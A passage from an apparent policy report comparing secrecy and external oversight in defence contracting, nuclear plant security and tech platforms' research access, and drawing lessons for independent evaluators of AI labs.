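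Fixed-price contracts for untried aircraft had also failed without special access secrecy. Lockheed's estimate for developing the C-5 transport aircraft and building the first batch rose from $1.3 billion in 1965 to $2.3 billion in 1968. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost expert, told Congress about the overrun, using the same kind of data that Christle would use later. The Air Force then abolished his job.

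Secrecy most likely delayed the warning about the A-12 that carried the most weight and made it easier to dismiss. If Christle had followed the programme from 1988, Betti could not have called him new to it, and Christle's office could have supported the Navy analyst in 1989. Betti might still have preferred the Navy's assurances. Abba admired Christle and later testified for the government against the contractors, so he is not a neutral witness, but the inspector general confirms when Christle got access.

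Stealth technology justified keeping the aircraft's design secret, but not hiding the cost figures from the Pentagon's own analysts, who could have obtained the necessary clearances. The public could also have been told more. The Congressional Research Service (1989) noted that Congress had demanded regular cost reports on the aircraft and had declared that releasing unclassified data about it would not harm national security. However, such reports could only be as accurate as the Navy's estimates, which remained too low.

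Secrecy later also hampered the courts. The contractors sued over the cancellation, arguing among other things that the government had withheld knowledge they needed. SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) records the Supreme Court's unanimous 2011 ruling that when trying a claim would disclose state secrets, courts should leave both sides where they were. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses ‘Rough Equity’ in Ruling on State Secrets* reports that the government had paid $2.7 billion and the companies had spent $3.88 billion, and quotes the court calling the result "rough, very rough, equity". The two sides settled in 2014.

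### Too many secrets

In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Moynihan, reported that the government's secrecy system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". Officials who see trivial documents stamped secret stop taking the stamps seriously, which makes leaks more likely. The commission also found that officials kept mixing secrecy that protected the country with secrecy that protected their own power. It cited a Pentagon task force that warned in 1970 that classifying technical information could do more harm than good by stifling critical discussion.

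The commission put spending on protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion in 1995, about half of it by industry. The total excludes the CIA, and the industry figure is an estimate from 23 companies.

The commission observed that much of the secrecy system dated from the early Cold War, and that measures officials had once called temporary were still in force years after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 1997 the United States faced different enemies, but the rules had barely changed.

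The commission wanted Congress to govern secrecy by law. According to RCFP's *Moynihan Commission calls overhaul secrecy system*, it also proposed that information stay classified for only ten years unless an agency renewed the decision, with a stricter test after thirty. Members of Congress who had served on the commission introduced a bill, but the bill never became law. Tom Blanton, who directs a private research group that campaigns for the release of government records, told Congress in 2016 that most of the recommendations had never been carried out (National Security Archive (2016)). Congress did pass a law to reduce overclassification in 2010, but the National Security Archive's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) points out that the law never defined "overclassification".

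Agencies can also withhold information that isn't classified. The commission counted more than 50 labels for "sensitive" unclassified material. In 2023 the Pentagon used one such label to block a GAO report's findings on delays to the Columbia-class submarine, and GAO could publish only the report's title, according to The Day's *Pentagon muzzles GAO's doubts about Columbia class submarine construction schedule* (2023). Nine days later the Navy Secretary told a congressional panel that the construction schedule had slipped by about six months, which makes it hard to believe that the delay itself was too sensitive to mention.

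The Pentagon had earlier made GAO delete figures on cost overruns in a class of small warships because it said they could help competitors. Steven Aftergood, a critic of government secrecy quoted in WorkBoat's *Citing sensitivity Pentagon axes LCS cost overrun data*, replied that the Pentagon could have disclosed the size of the overruns without the underlying details. METR made a similar point about Anthropic's report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

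### Watching staff and protecting them

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks. Three years later Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a large collection of files from the National Security Agency (NSA). The government expanded its monitoring of people with clearances and its protection for those who report wrongdoing, but at different rates.

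| Date | Monitoring | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Executive Order 13587 requires agencies with classified networks to run insider-threat programmes | The same order forbids those programmes to target disclosures that whistleblower laws protect |
| October 2012 | | Presidential Policy Directive 19 bars retaliation against intelligence agencies' employees, including through their clearances |
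| January 2013 | | Congress strengthens protection for defence contractors' employees, but leaves out work for intelligence agencies |
| May 2016 | A Pentagon rule gives cleared contractors until 30 November to set up insider-threat programmes | |
| January 2018 | | Congress extends protection to intelligence contractors' employees |

The 2016 rule requires each contractor to put a senior official in charge of its programme, train cleared staff to recognise warning signs, report what it learns to the government, and monitor activity on classified computers. AI labs do much of this voluntarily through their insider-risk programmes. They could also copy the order's ban on searching for protected disclosures, which would give their investigators a clear limit.

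Contractors' employees who worked for intelligence agencies had the weakest protection against retaliation. Directive 19 did not stop a private company from firing its own staff, and the 2013 law excluded intelligence work, which left a gap in protection until 2018. Neither would have protected Snowden anyway, because he went to journalists. The 2018 law leaves enforcement to the President, whereas an employee of an ordinary defence contractor can take a retaliation case to a federal court if the official process fails or takes too long.

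Monitoring has a mixed record. In 2017 the NSA took only days to identify Reality Winner, a contractor's employee who had sent a secret report on Russian hacking to a news site. Its records showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them had e-mailed the site from a work computer. But Harold Martin, another contractor, took secret files home for about twenty years before the FBI arrested him in August 2016. At the time of his arrest, contractors did not yet have to run insider-threat programmes, but the agencies he worked for had been under orders to run them for almost five years. Martin, unlike Winner, left investigators no published document to trace.

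In 2018 The Daily Beast reported on an unfinished review by the intelligence agencies' own watchdog, which had examined 190 complaints of retaliation for reporting problems at six agencies. Officials had upheld one, and it took them 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints must have been weak, and the review came too early to test the 2018 law. Still, an employee who saw those numbers could reasonably conclude that official protection might not save her career if she reported a problem.

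Reporting through official channels can lead to an investigation, even if those channels protect whistleblowers poorly. A complaint to the Pentagon's hotline about the use of special access rules on two Air Force programmes led to an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, *Allegations Relating to the Security Controls on Two Air Force Programs* (1999). The Office of Special Counsel, which receives federal whistleblowers' disclosures, asked for an inquiry by the Navy's inspector general into alleged security violations at the headquarters of the Navy's submarine missile programme (Department of Defense, 2014).

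### What carries over to AI labs

The largest difference between defence contractors and AI labs is the government's right to inspect them. When an acquisition official wanted Christle's office to see the A-12's figures, the Pentagon arranged access that day, and neither contractor could refuse. METR, Apollo and Transluce have to negotiate access with each lab, and no American body has general powers over AI labs like those of the European Commission. Some labs also sell to the Pentagon, which gives the government rights as a customer, but those rights cover the work it pays for and wouldn't normally let an auditor examine an unreleased model a lab had trained with its own money.

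Redacting a public report leaves a defence contractor's overseers with most of their power if they can still read the full version. The public knows one inspector general's report on an intelligence programme only by its title, *Management Assessment of an Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence Special Access (2012)*, but people who could change the programme could read the rest. An AI evaluator has no such power and depends much more on publishing what it finds, so a similar redaction could leave it with very little influence.

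Other lessons apply more directly to AI labs. When an evaluator comes for six weeks, as Transluce's team does, a lab can dismiss an unwelcome finding by raising Betti's objection to Christle, that the evaluator doesn't yet understand how things work there. Longer visits would weaken that excuse. Evaluators should also keep control of their own notes, or at least leave a copy with someone the lab's managers don't control, so that they aren't lost in a security review.

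The A-12 audits show that access alone does not guarantee effective oversight. The auditors had clearances, legal authority and a place on site at the plants, but they still missed the overpayments. The analysts who did find problems had no way to make a senior official respond. In April 1990 nobody required Betti to explain in writing why he rejected a warning, and the Navy ordered six more aircraft the following month. Transluce's right to send complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board deals with part of this problem, but the committee would also need to be required to explain in writing why it rejected a warning.

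## Did nuclear facilities become harder to scrutinise after attacks?

Until 2001, anyone could look up how a particular American nuclear power plant had done in its security inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, published almost everything its inspectors found, leaving out only details such as guards' orders and alarm layouts. It restricted this information in stages after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

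### What the regulator took down

The NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001), a notice to staff dated 4 October, announced that the agency was deleting its descriptions of individual plants and their emergency plans. The notice acknowledged that people could still find both on paper or microfiche around the country, but the agency would no longer make them "conveniently available". Six days later, the NRC shut its whole public website. It refused to give reporters a list of what it had deleted. Its *Response to Inquiries* (2001) explained that even the list might help someone trying to get the information.

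Michael Mariotte, who led the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, accepted that plants' security measures should stay secret, but objected that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also withholding notices of public meetings and reports on operating conditions, under criteria it had not published. He asked it to suspend licensing proceedings until people could read the documents again. The agency's chairman, Meserve (2001), replied that there was no reason to extend every schedule, but that the NRC would consider cases where missing documents had kept someone from meeting a deadline.

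| What the NRC withdrew | When | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Its public website | 10 October 2001 | The site reopened after about a week and staff restored material in stages, but 11 categories of documents did not return |
| New results of security inspections at power plants | August 2004 | Cover letters of inspection reports, after a decision in April 2006; no detailed findings by July 2008 |
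| Its online document library | 25 October 2004 | Documents returned in stages from November, those on nuclear materials last |
| All inspection reports on certain nuclear-fuel factories, including safety reports | 2004 | Many safety documents, with redactions, after a decision in 2007 |

The 11 categories of withdrawn documents included plants' coordinates, data on pools of spent fuel, and reports on earlier mock attacks. Congressman Edward Markey asked for a list of the documents in November 2001. The NRC (2004) sent him the categories three years later and apologised for an "inadvertent failure" to do so sooner.

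The NRC closed the document library in 2004 after inquiries drew its attention to sensitive papers about research reactors and users of radioactive materials. It had no quick way to remove only those papers. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a research and campaign group, attributed the closure to officials' embarrassment. But he also said that watchdog groups had pointed out sensitive documents to the NRC, which usually removed them, according to Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004). If so, the library did contain documents that should not have been public, and closing it for a few weeks was a crude but understandable response.

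Secrecy about fuel factories did more harm. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started an uncontrolled chain reaction. The public learned of the leak more than a year later, from an NRC report to Congress. The news would have helped a terrorist very little, but people in Erwin had an obvious interest in knowing.

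### Why the NRC stopped publishing inspection results

In March 2004 the NRC's commissioners decided to keep inspecting plants' security but publish none of the results. The agency announced this in August at its first public meeting on plant safety since the attacks, according to CBS News' *Feds Mum On Nuclear Lapses*. State officials, local police and other federal agencies would still receive relevant information.

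Tracy (2004), an NRC official answering the campaign group Public Citizen, described the results as sensitive but unclassified. Anyone could file a freedom-of-information request for them and, if the NRC refused, appeal and then go to court. Results from before the second quarter of 2004 stayed online because they were old and the plants had dealt with the problems.

In a statement that October, the NRC (2004) argued that even colour-coded ratings could help terrorists identify plants with weaknesses. This fear is reasonable, since an attacker would want to know which guards had performed worst.

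UCS (2008) replied that NRC staff had reviewed the same information after the attacks, found that it gave enemies no undue help, and put it back online. Plants also had to correct a weakness or compensate for it immediately, so a published finding should describe something an attacker could no longer exploit. UCS argued that if publication was still dangerous, the NRC must have little faith in the temporary fixes. This argument works well for a particular flaw, such as a broken detector, but less well for a plant's overall record, because a badly managed plant may develop new flaws as it corrects the old ones.

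UCS suspected that the commissioners feared bad publicity. Full-scale mock attacks on plants were due to resume in November 2004, and before 2001 the mock attackers had often won. The timing fits this suspicion, but UCS had no document proving it. Tracy said the agency acted because it had recognised "in hindsight" that information it used to publish could help attackers. He did not identify any new threat.

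### How a mock attack works

The NRC calls these tests "force-on-force" exercises. It first defines a "design basis threat", which sets the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The details are secret. For GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), auditors watched three force-on-force inspections at two sites.

The NRC gives a plant 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, which typically includes three mock attacks over three days. Before each exercise, staff walk around the site to check that nobody will get hurt. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment they would have to destroy to cause a release of radiation. Attackers and guards use laser equipment that registers hits, and observers called controllers accompany them. The exercise ends early if the guards stop the attack. If the guards fail, NRC inspectors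 stay until the plant has corrected the weakness or adopted an adequate temporary measure.

Security tests at nuclear plants were much easier before 2001. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), each plant was tested only once every eight years and could strengthen its defences for the test. The mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some participants carried rubber guns.

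After September 2001 the NRC suspended both these tests and its annual security inspections. It considered mock attacks unsafe while guards were on high alert, and it needed its staff to check that plants were following its new security orders. Trial exercises began in 2003, and annual inspections returned in early 2004. So for more than two years the attacks reduced what the regulator, as well as the public, learned about plants' security. An AI lab that suspended evaluators' visits after an attack could give similar reasons, which might justify a suspension of a few weeks.

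The new programme tested each plant once every three years. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress made this schedule a legal requirement, told the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest in the tests, and required yearly reports to Congress in classified and public versions.

### Guards testing guards

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, hired the security company Wackenhut, which already guarded about half the plants, to supply the mock attackers. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this "a blatant conflict of interest". *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (Wells, 2004), testimony for GAO, warned that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence. Wackenhut could lose a contract if its attackers defeated its own guards, and might win one if they defeated a competitor's.

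The NRC replied that the mock attackers would come from all the plants, that none would attack their own plant, and that their manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive. The last safeguard was weak because the chief executive was also responsible for the guard contracts. Zimmerman (2004), the NRC's head of nuclear security, stressed that the agency itself designed, ran and judged the tests, but a paper enclosed with his letter said that the attackers planned the attacks "in consultation with the NRC". A trained team from elsewhere was still an improvement, because in earlier years the attackers had sometimes been guards from the plant being tested.

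Wackenhut's guards had recently been involved in a cheating scandal at Y-12, a Department of Energy nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The department's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that computer simulations had predicted the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks in June 2003, but they won all four. Two guards had watched the simulations the day before, and the inspector general judged the results "tainted". Current and former guards also said that cheating, such as smearing mud or Vaseline on laser sensors, went back to the mid-1980s, long before Wackenhut took over. Investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them.

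GAO auditors saw lapses in the NRC's tests as well. During one safety walk, an employee made gestures that may have revealed the attackers' targets to the guards. At another point, volunteers without a security background served as controllers. Attackers got into the protected area of that plant in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. GAO considered the plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". The NRC made the company install more equipment before its inspectors left, and ordered a second test. The plant passed that test after the company spent another $37 million in six months.

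This is good evidence that oversight can work in private, provided the overseer can order changes. But GAO did not name the plant, so its neighbours could not find out how poorly it had done. The NRC's public report for 2005 to 2007 gave only a combined total, 10 findings from 66 force-on-force inspections. POGO's *Public Comments on "Security Inspection and Security Performance Assessment of NRC Licensees"* (2008) described the NRC's low totals as hard to believe, because a POGO staff member had attended more than 50 tests at Energy Department sites and seen failures at most of them. Those sites had to defend against a larger attacking force, so the comparison doesn't prove that the NRC was too lenient. Results for named plants would have helped outsiders judge whether it was.

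### What resident inspectors can see

While the NRC's website was closed, its resident inspectors kept working inside the plants, where they could watch daily work and question staff. But they concentrate on safety and, as GAO pointed out in 2003, are not security specialists. After 2001 the agency moved the security results in their reports to an addendum that it withheld from the public.

They were also a limited substitute for public scrutiny. In March 2007 a former security manager warned the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the warning to the plant's owner, Exelon, which reported finding no evidence. A guard then filmed his sleeping colleagues, and a New York television station broadcast the film that September. Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut, which supplied the guards.

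POGO reported that the publicity made other plants more vigilant, and that one operator told staff "we don't want a Peach Bottom here". POGO campaigns for openness, so it had reason to emphasise this effect. Even so, the film brought results that a private warning to the regulator, which had inspectors on site, had not.

### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12. They reached the building that stores most of the country's highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer. They didn't intend to steal uranium or hurt anyone, but a thief could have taken the same route. Y-12 had budgeted about $150 million for security that year.

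The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), published a month later, describes a series of failures:

- Alarms went off, but supervisors did not promptly send an officer to investigate.
- One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a camera at the activists and failed to notice them on the screen.
- A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months.
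- Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

Officials in Washington had believed Y-12 was one of their best sites. The site's quarterly security reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments, and the department used those reports to rate the contractors highly. In May 2012 a separate office within the department had concluded that the site would very probably detect intruders, but it had examined only the alarm system.

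The activists exposed weaknesses that closed oversight had only partly missed. Federal officials at Y-12 received a daily list of faulty equipment and knew that the repair backlog was growing, but neither they nor the contractors had worked out what all the faults together meant for security. The officials said the department's new oversight system did not let them order repairs as long as the contractor had identified a fault and adopted a temporary measure, such as sending a guard to look. One said that managers had told them not to evaluate "how" contractors did their work. The break-in therefore exposed a failure to act on known problems more than a failure to find them, much as the A-12 audits had. An evaluator who reads only an AI lab's own risk report depends on the lab just as the officials in Washington depended on Y-12's contractors.

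Publishing the daily fault list would have been reckless, and more publicity might not have helped. The inspector general had already reported in 2005 that guards in the Oak Ridge area, which includes Y-12, spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than planned and signed attendance sheets for training they had not received.

After the break-in, the contractors repaired most critical equipment, reduced false alarms, began adding barriers and cancelled a plan to cut 70 guard posts. The department put the guard force under the company that ran the rest of the site. That company's head retired, and the guard company, WSI Oak Ridge, lost its contract. But according to POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, only one of the contractors' employees lost his job, while others moved to new posts or retired.

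Cheating continued even as inspectors examined the site after the break-in. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that October that an inspector had found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. According to Oak Ridge Today, the copy's heading identified it as a test key, and the inspector general did not believe supervisors who said they had overlooked the heading. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* took a later audit, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), as a sign that physical protection was still an afterthought.

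Unlike the 2001 attacks, the break-in led to more official scrutiny. The inspector general published most of his findings, withheld some details for security reasons, and urged the Energy Department to reconsider its plans to reduce federal oversight. The failure was too widely known for the department to deny easily, whereas the 2001 attacks had not shown that any particular nuclear plant was badly guarded. A jury convicted the activists of sabotage in 2013, and they spent about two years in prison before an appeals court overturned that conviction.

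### Speaking up at Energy Department sites

A guard or technician who reported the broken cameras would have needed protection from retaliation by the contractor. In July 2016 GAO found that such protection was weak across the department's sites. In 20 years the department had issued only two notices of violation to contractors for unlawful retaliation. In 2013 it had decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its ban on retaliation against workers who raise nuclear safety concerns, although it had enforced that ban before.

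The department relied partly on contractors' own assessments of whether their employees felt free to raise concerns. GAO found the methods flawed and inconsistent, and thought they made workplaces look more open than they were. Sandra Black, who ran the employee concerns programme at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, said her employer fired her in early 2015 because she talked to GAO for this review.

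There is no sign that outside attacks caused this problem. The department rarely punished retaliation throughout the 20 years, which included long periods before the 2001 attacks and before the Y-12 break-in. Contractors have reasons to silence complaints even without an outside threat, because a bad report can cost them fees or a contract.

### Did the attacks cause the secrecy?

The timing of the NRC's first restrictions leaves little doubt that the 2001 attacks caused them. The agency decided to withhold inspection results two and a half years later, after staff had cleared the information for release. By then it had also widened its grounds for secrecy. In 2002 it withheld information that would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit", but by 2004 it withheld information that a terrorist could reasonably be expected to find useful. Fear of an attack was still justified because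 the 9/11 plotters had considered targeting nuclear plants, although NRC and intelligence officials told GAO that they knew of no specific plan to attack one.

The threat of a terrorist attack is a good reason to withhold coordinates, emergency plans and data on spent fuel. It is a weaker reason to withhold ratings of past security performance, and barely a reason to withhold safety reports about a leak.

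The exemptions from secrecy give mixed evidence about the reasons for it. Police and state officials could use the inspection results to protect plants, so sharing the results with them suggests a real concern about attackers. The nuclear industry was also allowed to comment on a secret draft of the new design basis threat in 2003. NRC staff dropped some weapons from the draft after companies objected, and the commissioners removed two more that staff had recommended including. The NRC attributed the staff's changes to further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. Companies had to know what they were defending against, but UCS's experts, who had attended almost monthly public meetings on plant security before the attacks, lost their chance to comment.

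The Union of Concerned Scientists proposed a temporary panel to check whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was withholding information for good reasons. Its members, including a reporter and someone from a public-interest group, would first have to qualify for access to sensitive information. The NRC could then have screened critics for the risk they posed instead of excluding them all.

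Plant operators disagreed about what was sensitive. In December 2007, after the Peach Bottom film, the NRC publicly asked them five questions about how attentive their guards were. Exelon's response was entirely public, but the response from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, was withheld in full, including the cover letter. UCS observed that one company must have disclosed too much or the other too little.

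The NRC reversed the restrictions most quickly where they interfered with its own work, such as hearings on reactor licences. It was slower to restore information that let outsiders judge how well plants were guarded. According to the NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008), the published cover letters could not reveal details of any finding. The agency was at the time asking the public what else to release.

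## What happened at tech platforms and animal-research laboratories after attacks?

American nuclear plants kept their resident inspectors after 2001 because federal rules required them. Google and Facebook had no such inspectors, so they could decide for themselves what to close when something went wrong. British animal-research laboratories were an intermediate case, because government inspectors could always visit them but for years the public learned very little about their work.

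### Google and the Aurora intrusion

In mid-December 2009, Google found that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. The security company McAfee later named the campaign Operation Aurora. Companies usually kept such thefts quiet, but Google disclosed this one on 12 January in *A new approach to China* (2010).

Google said the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, and that one of their main aims was to read the e-mail of Chinese human-rights activists. They had reached only two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but no messages. While investigating, Google discovered that other people had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of activists, probably by tricking them into giving up their passwords or infecting their computers. Google had started warning those affected before it went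 public. *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reports that one was a 20-year-old Tibetan activist at Stanford University, who heard about it from Google's chief legal officer.

Google also announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and in March 2010 it began sending Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google (2010) attributed this to the combination of the attack, the surveillance of activists and China's blocking of foreign websites. An attack can therefore help push a company towards openness, although uncensored search did not help outsiders check Google itself.

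Google did not specify what the attackers had stolen, and it left the other companies to decide whether to identify themselves. In April 2010 The New York Times reported that the stolen material included software for the password system that controls access to most of Google's services. Three years later, The Washington Post reported that the attackers had also reached records of US court orders for surveillance of Gmail users. There was good reason to keep quiet about those records, since China could have used them to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. Even so, for three years the public relied on an incomplete account that nobody outside Google and the government could check.

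Google rebuilt its defences over the following years so that a computer no longer gained special access just by being on the office network. From 2014 its engineers published papers explaining the new design. Publishing it followed Kerckhoffs's advice not to rely on a secret design, and let other companies copy and criticise it.

### The shooting at YouTube

On 3 April 2018 Nasim Aghdam shot three people at YouTube's headquarters in San Bruno, California, and then killed herself. She believed the company had censored her videos about veganism and fitness. She had entered a courtyard through a parking garage, according to Security Today's *YouTube to Increase Security After Shooting* (2018). Her attack is the case in this comparison that most resembles the 2026 attacks on AI companies' staff and offices, because a stranger with a grievance went to the workplace.

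The day after the attack, Google promised to increase security at all its offices worldwide, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. YouTube immediately added guards in San Bruno. Four months later, a city official told Business Insider that the company was considering fences, more surveillance and better access controls. Security experts did not expect tech companies to heavily fortify their offices. *Tech companies aim for easy access over brawny security at offices* (Reuters, 2018) reported that Silicon Valley companies wanted to stay part of the towns around them and were unlikely to post armed guards.

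There is no sign in the public record that YouTube restricted researchers or critics because of the shooting. News reports of its response describe only physical security measures, which fits an attack by someone who walked in from a garage. Nobody seems to have looked systematically for subtler effects, such as moderators becoming less willing to talk to the press, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing changed.

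YouTube even published more about its moderation that month. On 23 April it released its first report on enforcing its rules, which counted more than eight million videos removed in three months. YouTube had promised the report the previous December, under pressure over extremist videos and videos that exploited children, so the shooting did not prompt the decision to publish it, although Aghdam's complaint was about moderation.

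### Facebook closes its data feeds

The day after the shooting, Facebook cut off access to data that academics had used for years, because of a scandal that had broken on 17 March 2018. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built a personality-test app that gathered information on up to 87 million Facebook users, and he had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

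The danger to Facebook in this case was public anger and regulation. The episode was not quite an external threat, because neither Kogan nor the firm set out to harm the company. Facebook said that nobody had infiltrated its systems, and that Kogan obtained the data through the proper channels and then broke its rules by sharing it.

Researchers had mostly used Facebook's application programming interfaces, or APIs, which let one program request data from another. On 4 April, without giving researchers any warning, Facebook sharply reduced the data available through its APIs for pages, groups and events, and closed the public API of Instagram, which it owns, almost four months ahead of schedule.

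Three weeks later, the Australian media scholar Axel Bruns and colleagues answered with an open letter. They asked for a separate API for public-interest research, open to any university researcher working under the supervision of an ethics board or data-protection authority (Bruns, 2018, *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*). They also wanted permission to store data in secure archives where other scholars could check their results. They accepted that outsiders had misused data, but asked Facebook to distinguish between those who had and those who had not.

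Bruns's *After the 'APIcalypse'* argues that the platforms used the scandal to avoid scrutiny. He points out that a rogue company could still buy data from a reseller or collect it without permission, while a university with little money and an ethics board could do neither. His best evidence is Twitter, which tightened its own rules that July. It refused to renew the licence of Texifter, which sold Twitter data to academics, and would accept only business uses of the data, according to Texifter's chief executive. If Twitter had been worried about privacy, it should have been at least as concerned about marketing firms as about academics.

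The history of Facebook's own rules also supports him. Kogan's app reached so many people because it could collect information about the friends of those who installed it. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end that access, and had ended it for existing apps by 2015, three years before the cuts of April 2018. Some of the 2018 cuts still had a privacy purpose, since people who post in a group or sign up for an event may not expect strangers to collect their names. Bruns accepts that some of the changes may have been welcome, but the privacy case for restricting access to public pages is much weaker.

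Facebook offered researchers a replacement called Social Science One, in which two academics, Gary King and Nate Persily, ran a competition for access to its data. Applicants could not investigate Facebook's internal policies, decisions or product development. After peer review and an ethics review, King and Persily made the final choice, partly using private information from the company. Bruns objects that this amounts to a veto without appeal. King and Persily had openly acknowledged the trade-off, writing that few companies would help with research designed solely to evaluate their own actions.

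Bruns, an avowed activist for data access whose own field had lost its data, thought Facebook had first blamed Kogan because he was a convenient scapegoat, not as part of a long plan against scholars. He was blunter in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse* (2026), where he called the scandal "a convenient excuse". But Tromble (2021), in *Where Have All the Data Gone*, argued that relatively little had changed, because the platforms had always owned the APIs and never intended them for scholars. On that view, the scandal revealed how weak the researchers' position already was. The two accounts are compatible, because researchers whose access depends on a company's goodwill can lose it suddenly, whatever the company's motive.

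### Blocking the Ad Observatory

Some researchers stopped depending on the APIs. New York University's Ad Observatory project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they saw each one. This let the project check Facebook's public ad library for omissions.

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021), a director of product management at Facebook, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the company did so because the extension evaded its detection systems and collected information about people who had not installed it. According to Clark, Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the extension in 2020, given them 45 days to stop that autumn, and offered them a different dataset on advertising in the 2020 elections, which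 they declined. Clark added that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

The FTC rejected that last claim two days later. Samuel Levine, who ran the agency's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and noted that Facebook had since admitted its claim was inaccurate (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). He hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". He also complained that Facebook had promised his staff timely communication only the week before, then invoked the FTC's order without telling them.

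*Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (Vincent, 2021) reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the extension and called Facebook's privacy justification wrong. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021) cited independent researchers who had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad and could not collect personal posts.

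Facebook had reason to be strict about unauthorised data collection after Cambridge Analytica, and the NYU team had knowingly broken its terms. But the company could have let the project continue subject to an outside audit. The alternative it offered was no substitute, because researchers who only have data a company selected cannot find out what the company left out. In the FTC's letter, Levine wrote that it was not the agency's role to settle disputes between Facebook and outsiders, and he did not order Facebook to restore the accounts.

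### The end of CrowdTangle

Meta, formerly Facebook, closed another research tool, CrowdTangle, on 14 August 2024. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Watchdog groups used it widely, according to Ortutay's *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (2024). Meta had been limiting the tool and turning away new users for several years. NPR's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reported that more than 50,000 people had signed letters and petitions against the closure or for a six-month delay. The European Commission and members of both US parties also objected.

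The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, excludes most commercial newsrooms. Journalists can apply only if they work for a non-profit outlet or with a research institution, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. One advocate for researchers told Engadget that some searches had returned hundreds of results on CrowdTangle but fewer than 50 on the new library. This evidence is anecdotal, and the library includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked.

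No attack preceded the closure of CrowdTangle, and embarrassment seems a better explanation than security. In July 2021, The New York Times described a dispute among Facebook executives over the tool, after reporters used it to show that right-wing commentators dominated the list of posts with the most reactions. X, formerly Twitter, ended free research access to its API in 2023. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) groups that change with the end of CrowdTangle. X charged high prices for access that had been free, which suggests that money was a motive. The 2018 scandal may have made both closures easier, but it doesn't explain why they came five and six years later.

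### A legal right to data

The European Union responded by taking some control over researchers' access to data away from the companies. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data from them.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
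|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and the reactions to them | Posts that users reported; internal moderation rules; tests of new features |
| Who may apply | Researchers with or without an institution | Researchers at a research institution |
| Who decides | The platform, with the European Commission able to penalise a wrongful refusal | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland |
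| What applicants must show | Independence from commercial interests, secure handling of data and a project about systemic risks in the EU | The same, plus a promise to publish the results free of charge |

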